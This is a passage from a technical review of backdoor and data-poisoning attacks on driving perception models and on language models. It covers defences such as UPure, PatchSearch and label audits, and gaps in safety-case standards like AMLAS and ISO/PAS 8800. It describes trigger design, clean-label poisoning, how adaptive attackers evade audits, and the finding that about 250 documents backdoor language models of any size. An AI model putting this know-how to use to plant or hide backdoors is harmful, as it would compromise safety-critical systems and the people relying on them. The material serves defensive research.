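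Neither study tested LiDAR, a driving model or a physical object. The attacks also required detailed access to the model, which a contributor of road recordings doesn't have. The studies show that a backdoor can pass from one modality to another through a shared space, but they provide little evidence of how likely this is in a car.

Methods like SAL are the closest link to driving perception. SAL trains a LiDAR model to produce CLIP tokens, which puts LiDAR points into the same space as images and text. If a company's copy of CLIP contained a backdoor, a trigger in the photograph could give the LiDAR object the attacker's token. The LiDAR model would then learn to associate that token with the object's shape. This would again be poisoning through labels, but with a labelling model that has itself been compromised rather than one misled by its input. Both versions are equally untested.

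### When one modality carries the whole backdoor

A backdoor planted in two modalities may work through only one. Wang, Dai and colleagues call this backdoor modality collapse in *When One Modality Rules Them All* (March 2026). They studied InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They put one trigger in the picture, such as a pair of glasses, and another in the instruction, such as a particular word. The triggers were meant to make the model produce a chosen target picture instead of the requested edit.

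To separate the two triggers' contributions, they scored how much closer the output was to the target picture than to the normal edit. They then computed the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. With two triggers, it averages the effect of adding the image trigger alone and the effect of adding it when the text trigger is already there:

> image contribution = ½ [score(image) − score(none)] + ½ [score(both) − score(text)]

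In an invented example, the score is −0.50 with no trigger, −0.49 with the image trigger, 0.45 with the text trigger and 0.45 with both. Each trigger's contribution is the average of the increase it causes alone and the increase it causes when added to the other trigger. The image trigger contributes ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0 = 0.005, and the text trigger contributes ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.94 = 0.945. The two contributions add up to the full increase of 0.95.

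In one test with 5% of the data poisoned, the text trigger contributed 0.9532 and the image trigger 0.0045. Across all 18 combinations of trigger pair, poisoning rate and poisoning method, the text trigger contributed at least 0.74 and the image trigger at most 0.14. The two triggers together never had more effect than the sum of their separate effects.

In half of the tests, every poisoned sample contained both triggers, so the model could learn the easier one and ignore the other, which makes collapse unsurprising. In the other half, each poisoned sample contained only one trigger, and the image trigger was still weak. The model therefore didn't learn the image trigger properly even when it was the only sign of the target picture.

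This limits what the May and October results imply. In those studies, the attacker had full access to the model and calculated an input that would reach an existing backdoor. An attacker who has to choose a fixed pattern in advance may find that the model hardly learns it in one modality. However, collapse can also make an attack easier, since the attacker only needs to control the dominant modality.

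*When One Modality Rules Them All* tested one image-editing model, where text may dominate because the instruction determines what the model should do. Camera and LiDAR data, by contrast, describe the same objects. *BadFusion* shows that a camera trigger can override correct LiDAR points, but it didn't put a trigger in the LiDAR data, so it doesn't show which sensor would dominate if both contained one.

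## What defences achieve without reviewing every sample

Reviewing every unlabelled sample would remove the reason for using unlabelled data, so Carlini suggests having software pick out a small number of suspicious samples for people to review. This review is also easier than labelling. For example, reviewers only have to decide whether a picture looks anything like a dog, not which of the more than 100 dog breeds in ImageNet it shows.

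Checking whether each image matches its label would probably catch a blend of a bird and a frog, but it would miss a horse with a faint grid over it, because the image still looks like a horse and its label is correct. Backdoor defences therefore look for other signs of poisoning, or try to damage triggers without finding them. They usually depend on a guess about what the trigger looks like.

### Adding noise to every image

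Lee and colleagues' method, UPure, works without identifying which images are poisoned. It slightly alters every unlabelled image before training, in the part of the image where they expect the trigger to be.

An image is a sum of patterns that change slowly or quickly from pixel to pixel. Suppose a trigger raises the brightness of a row of pixels by 30, 0, 30, 0 and so on. This is the same as adding a constant 15 and then alternating between +15 and −15. The constant only brightens the row, while the alternation is the fastest change a row of pixels can have. Most of what makes a horse recognisable changes more slowly. UPure uses this difference in three steps:

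1. Convert the image into a grid of numbers that give the strength of each pattern, from slow changes to fast ones.
2. Add random noise to the quarter of the grid that holds the fastest changes in both directions.
3. Convert the grid back into an image, blank out a patch, and train as usual.

The paper's headline result is that UPure cut attack success from 99.78% to 0% for FlexMatch on STL-10. Lee and colleagues tested 18 combinations of training method and dataset against the repeating grid, and attack success fell below 2% in 17 of them. The exception was ReMixMatch on CIFAR-10, where it was still 29.62%. UPure needs no trusted images beyond the developer's usual labelled set.

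With UPure, FixMatch lost 1.8 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but ReMixMatch lost 10.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 9.2 on STL-10. UPure also lowers accuracy when the data was never poisoned. On clean CIFAR-10 images, FixMatch reached 87.96% with UPure, while Lee and colleagues give its normal accuracy as roughly 92%.

The defence assumes that the trigger consists of fine detail. It also stopped a trigger much less visible than the grid, but that trigger was repetitive too. A small noisy area left the backdoor in place, and a developer who has never seen the trigger can't check whether the area is large enough.

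### Searching for a small patch

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, made the opposite assumption about the trigger. Their method, PatchSearch, looks for a small patch that strongly influences a model, and it needs neither labels nor trusted images:

1. Train an encoder on the suspect data and sort the images into 1,000 clusters by their features.
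2. For a sample of images, find the small square that contributes most to the image's place in its cluster.
3. Paste that square onto 1,000 other images and count how many move to the same cluster. A piece of ordinary fur moves few of them, while a trigger moves many.
4. Repeat this in the most suspicious clusters, dropping a quarter of the clusters each round. Only about 6% of the images ever need a score.
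5. Use the 20 highest-scoring patches to train a classifier that recognises the trigger, remove every image it flags, and train a new model on the rest.

In one test, the attacker had put a patch on half of the images in the target class, about 650 of the 127,000 images in ImageNet-100. PatchSearch found 98% of the patched images. It removed 1,115 images on average, of which about 460 were clean, less than 0.4% of the data. In the example Tejankar and colleagues highlight, a backdoored model classified 38.2% of triggered images correctly. A model retrained on the filtered data reached 63.7%, close to the 64.6% of a model trained only on clean data.

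PatchSearch works only if the first model has learned the backdoor well. With one combination of network and training method, the attack was too weak for PatchSearch to detect, so Tejankar and colleagues searched with a different model that was easier to attack. The main tests also used fixed patches covering about 5% of the image. PatchSearch would probably miss the trigger that Li and colleagues used against self-supervised learning, because it is spread faintly across the whole image.

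Tejankar and colleagues also tried pasting parts of training images into one another. This weakened the backdoor and improved accuracy on clean images, but did not remove the backdoor. It worked best together with PatchSearch, which also gives the developer poisoned files to trace to their source.

### Watching how predictions spread

Carlini's chain of blended images can be detected in the dataset because any three blends lie on a straight line in pixel space. Random sampling on one graphics processor found them in under ten minutes. This test misses the version made with a generative network. Grouping images by similarity and removing the largest group stopped both versions, but Carlini notes that small shifts or colour changes would probably defeat this defence too.

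His stronger defence monitors training. An ordinary unlabelled image gets its label from the influence of many others, but a blend gets it mostly from the blend before it. After every epoch, the developer records the model's prediction for each unlabelled image. If one image influences another, a change in the prediction for the first should show up in the prediction for the second an epoch later.

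Suppose the probability of "bird" for one blend rises from 0.10 to 0.60 and then to 0.95, changes of +0.50 and +0.35. The next blend's probability changes by the same amounts one epoch later. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of changes, which is 0 here. A low score means strong influence. If an ordinary image's probability instead changes by +0.20 and +0.45 in those later epochs, its score is 0.30² + 0.10² = 0.10. Carlini averages this score over the five images that influence each image most.

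With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, clean images had an average score of about 0.02, and every poisoned image scored below 0.0002. The method separated the two groups perfectly in every task tested. When an attack failed to change the victim image's label, the method still found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with 0.2% poisoned, a person would then review about 150 images instead of 50,000. Removing the flagged images had no significant effect on clean accuracy. The main drawback is having to train the model twice.

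The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, because the model's predictions for such images change together. CIFAR-10 has few near-duplicates, but a recording from a car consists largely of them, so the same method might flag thousands of harmless frames.

Carlini did not test the method on backdoors. Horse images containing the trigger get their labels mainly from ordinary horse images, so they may not depend on one another as the blended images do. But Connor and Emanuele saw the model switch nearly all their poisoned images to the target class at about the same time, and a developer might be able to detect such a sudden change.

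### When augmentation helps

Self-training replaces any labels an attacker has supplied, but this may not remove a backdoor if the unlabelled images also contain the trigger. In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this with a model that had learned a backdoor from a labelled part of CIFAR-10. Further self-training on clean unlabelled images cut attack success from 100% to 0.81%, but attack success stayed at 100% when 10% of the unlabelled images carried the trigger. The model already associated the trigger with the target class, so it gave triggered images the attacker's label again.

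Pal and colleagues change how the model labels its own training images. They crop away half of each originally labelled image, enlarge the rest and turn it upside down before the model predicts a label. The student model then learns that label for the unaltered image. If the crop or flip disrupts the trigger on a picture of a ship, the model is more likely to recognise the ship, and the student learns that the trigger can appear on ships. Pal and colleagues report that attacks succeed much less often overall, but claim protection only "to a certain extent" when the unlabelled data is poisoned too.

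This is consistent with the success of the repeating grid, which Shejwalkar and colleagues designed to survive this kind of alteration, because the two attacks fail under different conditions. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned image shows a ship but is labelled "horse", so hiding the trigger exposes the false label. In the clean-label attack, the poisoned image shows a horse, so hiding the trigger still gives "horse", the label the attacker needs.

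Cropping also leaves most of a repeating pattern recognisable, and a grid looks much the same upside down. In supervised training, strong augmentation reduced the grid attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 only from 99.8% to 88.9%.

The result depends on choosing the right alteration. Pal and colleagues chose theirs by trying many on test images that contained the trigger, and found that no single one worked against every backdoor. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run that comparison. They also applied the alteration to only part of the data, because using it on all of the data would have reduced accuracy too much.

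Wang and colleagues designed *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* specifically for clean-label attacks on semi-supervised learning. It combines three measures:

- It blurs the images, which weakens fine patterns such as the grid.
- Early in training, it teaches the model which classes an unlabelled image does not belong to. The trigger is then harder to use as a shortcut, since the model would have to learn to rule out nine classes instead of learning one.
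- Later, it mixes unlabelled images with clean labelled ones. If a mixture is 70% a labelled ship and 30% a triggered horse, its target is also 70% "ship", so the trigger becomes associated with ships. Over many mixtures, it appears with every class.

Together these measures cut the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%. Wang and colleagues report that the first two measures reduced clean accuracy, but that adding the mixing eliminated this loss. When Lee and colleagues used blurring alone, FixMatch's accuracy fell by 28 points on CIFAR-10 but only 1.2 on SVHN. The method's mathematical guarantee covers how well the model learns the ordinary task, but puts no limit on attack success.

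### Repairing a model after training

A developer can also try to remove a backdoor from a finished model. Fine-tuning continues training on clean labelled images. Fine-pruning first deletes the parts of the network that clean images don't activate, because the backdoor may use them, and then fine-tunes the rest. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes one copy of the model and trains the original to match the copy's internal signals.

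Shejwalkar and colleagues tried all three against the repeating grid, and Lee and colleagues later tried them again. Each cell gives the two groups' results in that order, as percentage attack success rates.

| Dataset and method | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 88.1 / 97.5 | 81.5 / 3.6 | 82.6 / 95.0 | 64.0 / 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ReMixMatch | 84.3 / 83.7 | 76.8 / 1.8 | 81.8 / 88.6 | 61.3 / 1.8 |
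| SVHN, FixMatch | 97.1 / 98.8 | 95.2 / 2.2 | 98.1 / 99.2 | 92.1 / 1.6 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 83.7 / 88.7 | 79.4 / 0.4 | 80.8 / 94.9 | 80.4 / 1.1 |

Both groups found that pruning doesn't work here, but their results for fine-tuning were very different. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that the backdoor survives fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced attack success to below 9% in all 18 combinations they tested and lowered clean accuracy by at most about four points, which makes it nearly as good as UPure.

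The amount of clean data may explain part of the difference. Shejwalkar and colleagues fine-tuned on the labelled set that the model had already trained on, which was just 100 images for FixMatch on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues describe their clean data once as the labelled training set and once as an extra 5% of the labelled data. If the 5% refers to CIFAR-10's full training set, they had 2,500 images. However, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned on 5% of the clean training data in *From Toxic to Trustworthy*, and the attacks still succeeded 60.62% of the time on average. They used different attacks and a different network, so their result doesn't settle whether the amount of clean data matters.

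These developers also usually lack a large trusted set. Carlini notes that someone who had one would have had little reason to turn to semi-supervised learning. A car company with a large archive of human labels is in a better position, and the disagreement over fine-tuning is worth resolving for such a company. In other studies, backdoors in lane detectors and self-supervised encoders survived further training on clean data, so the company should not count on fine-tuning to remove them.

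Shejwalkar and colleagues tested two more defences that are poorly suited to semi-supervised learning. Anti-backdoor learning treats the samples a model learns fastest as poisoned. FixMatch's strong distortions made poisoned and clean images look equally hard to learn, and attack success didn't fall. Strip, which checks inputs while the model is in use, heavily disturbs each input and flags it if the prediction stays the same. It caught over 90% of triggered images on SVHN with FixMatch, where the backdoor worked almost every time, but failed in the three other settings, where attack success was between 80% and 90%.

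Other methods search a trained model for the trigger by calculating which pattern would push images into one class, then train the model to ignore that pattern. None of the five defences above works this way. The search is easier for a small trigger than for a faint pattern over the whole image, which leaves far more possibilities.

Zhang and colleagues used poisoned data to repair the model. They first treated it with clean images, then removed the labels from the poisoned data and trained on it with a version of FixMatch. Average attack success fell from nearly 100% to 1.89%, and clean accuracy rose by 4.43 points. The poison consisted mostly of false labels, so deleting the labels removed most of it. The clean-label attack exploits this same training method, and deleting labels does not stop it because its triggered images are correctly labelled.

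### Checking labels against images

With a few trusted images, a developer can also compare each stored label with what the image shows. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs about ten verified images per class. It averages the features of these images to get a prototype for each class, and trains on a sample only if its label matches the class of the nearest prototype. It also makes the model unlearn samples whose features lie far from those of every verified image.

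The two checks catch different attacks. A strong backdoor makes poisoned samples stand out in the features. An attacker can prevent this by adding cover samples, which carry the trigger and a correct label, but the backdoor then forms more slowly and the model can still be used to identify the false labels. The defence kept the success rate of all three main attacks below 10% and clean accuracy above 90%, while each of the eight competing defences failed against at least one attack. Training took about 15% longer.

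In FixMatch, the label check would be circular because the label is already the model's own guess. The check suits auto-labelled data better because another model produced the labels and stored them. In both cases, it does little to catch an image of a horse that contains the trigger and is correctly labelled "horse", so the developer would have to rely on the check for unusual features.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) shows that how well poisoned labels can be found by comparing each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours depends heavily on which model supplies the features. The attacker changes 3% of the labels in supervised CIFAR-10 training, without altering any images, and creates a backdoor that works up to 99.7% of the time. For dogs relabelled as cats, the check ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one only 55% of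 the time when it used the poisoned model's features, barely better than chance, because that model had learned to treat the mislabelled dogs as cats. The figure was 97% with features from DINOv2, a public image encoder that had never seen the labels.

Dey and Islam's best audit compares each image with the average of every class. If a picture labelled "cat" has a similarity of 0.55 to the average cat and 0.70 to the average dog, its score is the difference, 0.15, and the developer deletes the images with the highest scores. When the attacker wanted trucks classified as deer, deleting 6% of the data cut attack success from 99.7% to 0.2%. For the three other pairs, including dogs as cats and cars as trucks, about a quarter of triggered images still fooled the new model. In the two pairs with full results, clean accuracy rose by more than 2.5 points because the audit removed so many false labels.

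They also warn against judging a defence by how well it ranks suspicious samples, because most of the ranking concerns images that nobody would delete anyway. On images of dogs and cats, a standard method for finding label errors ranked samples slightly better overall than their audit, but the model trained on the images it selected had an attack success rate of 67.3%, compared with 25.7% for the audit.

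The audit should catch an image of a frog that self-training has labelled "bird", although Dey and Islam did not test that. It would miss clean-label poison, because those labels agree with the images. It also needs an encoder that works well on the kind of data involved. DINOv2 can classify 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly from their neighbours, but it may be less accurate on unusual sensor data.

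### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Carlini did not try to evade his own monitoring, but he expects future attackers to try. In the chain attack, for example, the blends' scores would look more normal if the blends also influenced ordinary images and took labels from them.

Dey and Islam tested an informed attacker, who had the defender's encoder and scoring code and changed only labels that would get a low score. The audit that had worked best against an attacker who didn't know about it was the easiest to evade. It found only 1.4% of the changed labels on dogs and cats, while a simpler check of nearest neighbours found 58.5%.

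However, having to stay hidden weakened the attack more than deleting images did. The original attack succeeded 94.7% of the time. When the attacker targeted the best audit, the success rate was about 22% to 24% after the defender deleted suspicious images, and only four or five percentage points higher without deletion. Switching to an audit that the attacker had not expected made no clear difference to the finished model. Dey and Islam's attacker could choose which labels to change but did not redesign the whole attack, so a more determined attacker might do better.

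Lee and colleagues did not test UPure against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker would look for a trigger that changes slowly across the image and so avoids the noise. This may be difficult, because Shejwalkar and colleagues tried a gradual brightness ramp and a wave pattern, and neither produced a working backdoor. But Feng and Li used a neural network to generate effective triggers that did not have to repeat. An attacker could train that network on images that UPure had already processed.

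PatchSearch and UPure constrain the attacker differently, since a large enough patch can escape PatchSearch, whereas UPure removes fine patterns. A developer could use both, but someone would then have to test the combination against triggers of intermediate size and coarseness, and measure how much it reduces accuracy.

### What changes with boxes and point clouds

All the measurements in this section come from image classifiers, mostly on CIFAR-10, and none involved LiDAR or object detection. Several of the defences would need substantial changes to work with either.

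Noise in the fine detail of an image would not remove a traffic cone or a ball on a car's roof. It might do more harm to the image of a distant pedestrian, which is mostly fine detail. A point cloud has no regular pixel grid, so UPure could not process one without first converting it. PatchSearch sorts whole images into clusters, but a street scene contains many objects, and a developer would probably have to cut out each one first. Carlini's monitoring needs one prediction per sample in every epoch, but a detector's boxes can move, appear and disappear between epochs.

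Label audits would be the easiest to adapt. When a camera model labels LiDAR data, the developer could crop the part of the photograph corresponding to each box and compare it with the stored class, using an encoder that wasn't involved in the labelling. This could catch a cyclist labelled as a vehicle, unless the same printed surface fooled both models. It might work less well for cars and trucks, one of the pairs for which part of the attack survived in Dey and Islam's tests. If the labelling model missed the cyclist, there would be no box to check.

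## What safety cases assume about data review

None of these defences removes every kind of poison, so a company that trains on unreviewed data has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and then convince others that it is. Safety engineers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Part of the safety case for a perception model concerns its training data. The published guidance on that part was written mostly with human labels and accidental errors in mind.

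### How the argument about training data works

AMLAS is a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers have applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

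An AMLAS safety case starts with a broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For data, the argument runs as follows:

1. The data used to train and test the model are sufficient.
2. This is true if the data requirements are strict enough to make a safe model possible, and if the collected data meet them.
3. The collected data meet the requirements if they have four properties. They are relevant (they resemble what the model will encounter in use), complete (they cover conditions such as rain and darkness), accurate (mainly in their labels) and balanced (they include enough examples of each class).
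4. Validation results support each property, and a log records how the developers collected and processed the data, and why.

All four properties describe the contents of the dataset. None of them concerns who had an opportunity to change it.

AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, and Paterson and colleagues leave unsupervised tasks to future work. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, has a wider scope. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), its data rules also apply to semi-supervised and unsupervised learning, so they cover models trained on pseudo-labels. Developers must manage each dataset from collection to maintenance, look for shortcomings that could make the system unsafe, and trace their root causes. An attacker could be one of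 those causes, so developers could include poisoning in this analysis without any change to the specification.

### A detector for traffic signs

In January 2025, the British standards body BSI published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). It builds part of a safety case for a camera model that detects traffic signs. Hawkins is also the first author of the AMLAS guidance, and Paterson and colleagues use nearly the same example, so these documents share one approach.

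In the example, the car's model must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a nonexistent one in no more than about 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins combines these into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The model must meet this requirement in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

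The dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. The developers set aside 20% of each class for internal testing. The table lists the main data requirements and the evidence for each.

| Property | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's own camera and show signs used in the UK | A comparable camera with the same resolution; the team removed signs not used in the UK |
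| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Mostly manual labelling by trained staff, with random checks of the boxes |
| Balance | Equal numbers of each sign | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and dropped surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | Images cover every realistic combination of weather, light and damage | The team counted images for each condition and added synthetic ones where heavy rain was scarce |

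People who took no part in development then create a separate verification dataset, with extra images of difficult cases such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light.

This process would catch many ordinary problems, including inaccurate bounding boxes, a lack of rainy scenes and signs from the wrong country. Suppose an attacker gets 104 poisoned images into the collection, 0.2% of the total. Each shows a real stop sign with a small sticker, photographed with a similar camera, and the labelling team draws the box correctly. All the evidence in the table remains valid, but the model could still learn to treat the sticker as evidence of a stop sign.

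Hawkins does not discuss malicious data. The example covers only part of ISO/PAS 8800, so readers can't infer from it how the full specification deals with attackers.

### When the labels are right

Safety engineers call a doubt that could undermine a claim a defeater, and often phrase it with the word "unless". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone whose battery has enough charge for the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. The labels on the poisoned stop signs are accurate, so the doubt applies to the inference that a model trained on them has learned the right features.

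Safety engineers have good reasons to care about label accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which three specialists labelled images first by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the second set of labels. But discussion helps only when reviewers disagree, and they would agree on how to label a stop sign with a sticker on it. Feng and Li's attack also succeeded even though the labels were correct.

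Manual labelling blocks some attacks. A person would not copy a false label along Carlini's chain of blended images, or label a cyclist as a vehicle because a printed surface caused an image model to make that error. If a company replaces its labelling staff with an auto-labeller, it loses this protection, and staff training records no longer support the accuracy claim. The company would need new evidence, such as the auto-labeller's error rate for each class, measured against human labels.

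The developers in Hawkins's example also start from the weights of a perception model for a self-driving truck. Hawkins justifies this by the similarity of the driving scenes, which is a sensible argument about performance but gives no assurance about the truck model's training data. A backdoor in the truck model's weights might survive the new training, as several have in experiments, even if all 52,000 new images were clean.

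### What a random sample can find

Hawkins relies on random sampling to check the boxes but does not give a sample size. If a share *p* of the dataset is poisoned and a reviewer looks at *n* randomly chosen samples, then

> chance of seeing at least one poisoned sample = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.2% of the images are poisoned, the chance that 500 samples are all clean is 0.998 to the power of 500, or about 37%, so the reviewer has a 63% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,500 samples, or 3% of the images in the example, which a company could easily review.

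If 100 of the 10 million frames in a driving dataset are poisoned, reviewers would need to sample about 300,000 frames at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned frame. At one minute per frame, reviewing them would take 5,000 hours.

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every poisoned sample they see. If the reviewer recognises only a share *r* of them, *p* × *r* replaces *p* in the formula. People spotted Zhang and colleagues' fake cars 13.5% of the time, which is a rough guide to *r*. At that rate, the chance of finding poison by reviewing 500 samples falls from 63% to about 13%. The table shows how many samples are needed for a 95% chance.

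| Poisoning rate | Reviewer recognises every poisoned sample | Reviewer recognises 13.5% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 2,200 |
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 11,100 |
| 0.001% (100 in 10 million) | 300,000 | 2.2 million |

Zhang and colleagues' participants were not professional labellers, and a trained reviewer who knew what to look for could do much better. A reviewer who only checks bounding boxes might do worse, because in Hawkins's example the check is whether the box contains the whole sign, and a stop sign with a sticker passes it.

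A single stop sign with a sticker also looks like ordinary vandalism. A reviewer would probably become suspicious only after seeing the same sticker on several stop signs and on nothing else. If 0.2% of the images are poisoned, a sample of 1,500 contains three poisoned images on average. The reviewer needs to sample about 3,150 images to have a 95% chance of drawing at least three.

Sampling each class separately can greatly reduce the review needed to catch clean-label attacks, which poison only the target class. If the 100 poisoned frames all show a rare class with 10,000 frames, they make up 1% of it, and about 300 samples from that class are enough. A company with 20 classes could review 300 from each, or 6,000 in total, instead of 300,000. The method fails for common classes, because a target class that appears in 5 million frames would require about 150,000 samples. Software that selects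 suspicious samples could reduce these numbers, but only for the kinds of trigger it can detect.

### Tests that never show the trigger

Under ISO/PAS 8800, verification must provide evidence that the system meets its requirements and confidence that it has no "unintended functionality". A backdoor is clearly unintended functionality, and a score of 0.90 is poor evidence that the system doesn't have one.

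The internal test data come from the same collection as the training data, so if the collection contains 104 poisoned stop signs, about 21 of them end up in the test set. The backdoored model has learned to associate the sticker with "stop", so it labels these 21 images correctly, which may even raise its score slightly. The test set doesn't reveal the backdoor because the error appears only when the sticker is on another type of sign, and the attacker put it only on stop signs.

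Hawkins and colleagues want the contents of the separate verification dataset hidden from the developers so that they can't tune the model to it. This makes the measured score more trustworthy, but it doesn't make the dataset any more likely to include a speed-limit sign with the attacker's sticker on it.

A few images with the sticker might turn up by chance, since the example includes tests with damaged signs. Suppose 10 of 10,000 verification images show the sticker on other signs and the model gets all ten wrong. These errors lower simple accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so a model comfortably above the required accuracy would still pass. A tester who looked through the individual mistakes might notice the sticker in all ten.

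Gohar and colleagues call the underlying fallacy arguing from ignorance, such as concluding that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. A clean verification result is useful evidence about the conditions the testers tried. Paterson and colleagues advise testers to gather data with an adversarial mindset. A team could extend this to possible triggers by putting stickers, mud and tape on signs of every class. This would be cheap and could expose a crude backdoor, though no team can try every pattern.

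Mathematical proof has a similar limit. The example uses DeepCert, a tool that can prove that haze below a certain strength will not change the model's answer for any of the tested images. This works because engineers can describe haze with a formula, which they can't do for a sticker they have never seen.

### Whether a bigger dataset dilutes the poison

Experiments with language models count against any claim by a company that its dataset is too large for an outsider to poison effectively. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports that the number of malicious documents needed to create a backdoor stayed nearly constant as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and their training data grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or pieces of text.

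Davies and Gal (2025) point out in a summary of the study that about 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour they trigger as low-stakes, so more complex behaviour might require a different number of documents.

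These experiments tested only language models, and the result might not carry over to perception models. A perception model may train on thousands of clean images of cyclists for every poisoned one, and these give it many other ways to recognise a cyclist. Studies of poisoned images and point clouds mostly report success rates for a given share of poisoned data in a dataset of fixed size, so they can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. Researchers could test this by keeping 100 poisoned images, increasing the clean data from 50,000 images to 5 million, and measuring the attack success rate at each step.

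How much data review helps depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the dataset or a fixed number of samples. If it needs 0.2% of the data, poisoning 10 million frames takes 20,000 samples, and 1,500 random checks will probably include at least one. If 100 samples are enough for a dataset of any size, the reviewer needs 300,000 checks for the same chance of including one. Until someone has measured this for perception models, a safety case shouldn't count the size of the dataset as protection.

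### Two sensors with the same teacher

Many safety arguments rely on redundancy. If the camera model misses a cyclist, the LiDAR model should still detect the cyclist, and both will rarely fail at once. This holds only if their failures are independent. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event makes both fail. Training one sensor's model on labels from another's can cause such failures.

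Suppose each model misses one cyclist in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both models miss the same cyclist with a probability of

> 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Now suppose both models learned from labels that a single image model produced. That image model always overlooked cyclists with a certain kind of cargo box, so both trained models overlook them too. One cyclist in 2,000 carries such a box, a share of 0.0005. To keep each model's overall miss rate at 0.001, let it also miss about 0.0005 of the other cyclists, independently of the other model. Then

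> chance that both miss = 0.0005 + 0.9995 × 0.0005 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0005

Both models now fail together for one cyclist in 2,000, which is 500 times the rate predicted in the safety case. Each model alone still misses one in 1,000, so testing them separately would show no change.

If the box were rarer, carried by one cyclist in 100,000, both models would fail together about 11 times in a million instead of once. A test with 10,000 cyclists would have only about a 10% chance of including such a box. These averages matter even less if an attacker planted the error, because the attacker can bring the box to a chosen place. The relevant figure is then the chance that both models fail when the box is present, which is 100% in this example.

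Requirements for redundancy tend to focus on hardware and software. In a worked example, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues require a car to use at least three independent types of sensing (satellite positioning, camera and radar), with the corresponding algorithms, to confirm that it is on a suitable road, but they don't require separate sources of training labels. Hawkins and colleagues allow a lighter burden of proof for a learned component when components that don't use machine learning provide redundancy. A LiDAR model trained on camera-made labels wouldn't qualify, although a simple check for any solid object ahead might.

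Shared training can also weaken the tests. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model evaluates driving, the value of its evaluation depends on whether the model is sufficiently independent of the system being evaluated. Waymo's driving model and its Critic share a foundation model, so the Critic may not be independent enough. The same concern applies to any test set labelled by the auto-labeller that labelled the training set. If the auto-labeller missed every cyclist with a cargo box, the test would not penalise a detector for missing them too.

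### Attackers in the Qualcomm framework

Qualcomm's dataset framework is a more detailed attempt to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to driving data and, unlike the traffic-sign example, includes auto-labelling. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine safety properties from the specification: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence means no information leaks between the training and test data, for instance through consecutive frames of one video. It doesn't require the labels to come from separate sources.

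When Abbaspour and colleagues assess published datasets, they define integrity as controls against data corruption or processing errors, although the term might suggest protection against poisoning. They find explicit evidence of integrity for KITTI, in part because it has calibrated sensors and reference labels. Several research groups have planted backdoors by altering their own copies of KITTI, so such evidence gives little assurance about the copy a developer uses.

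The sample tests are also about ordinary mistakes. One requirement is that a dataset contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated. This catches a dataset of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated, but not a fully annotated dataset of 11,000 images in which 22 are poisoned.

Other parts of the framework could cover attacks with little change. Engineers use a list of words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to imagine how a dataset could fall short, and they could add "tampered with" to the list. In another method, error guessing, experts think of a likely mistake, such as a detector taking shadows for obstacles, and create data to test for it. They could also guess likely triggers and create data to test for those. Abbaspour and colleagues don't take these steps. They call dataset security imperative but leave attacks on datasets, access control and threat modelling to future research.

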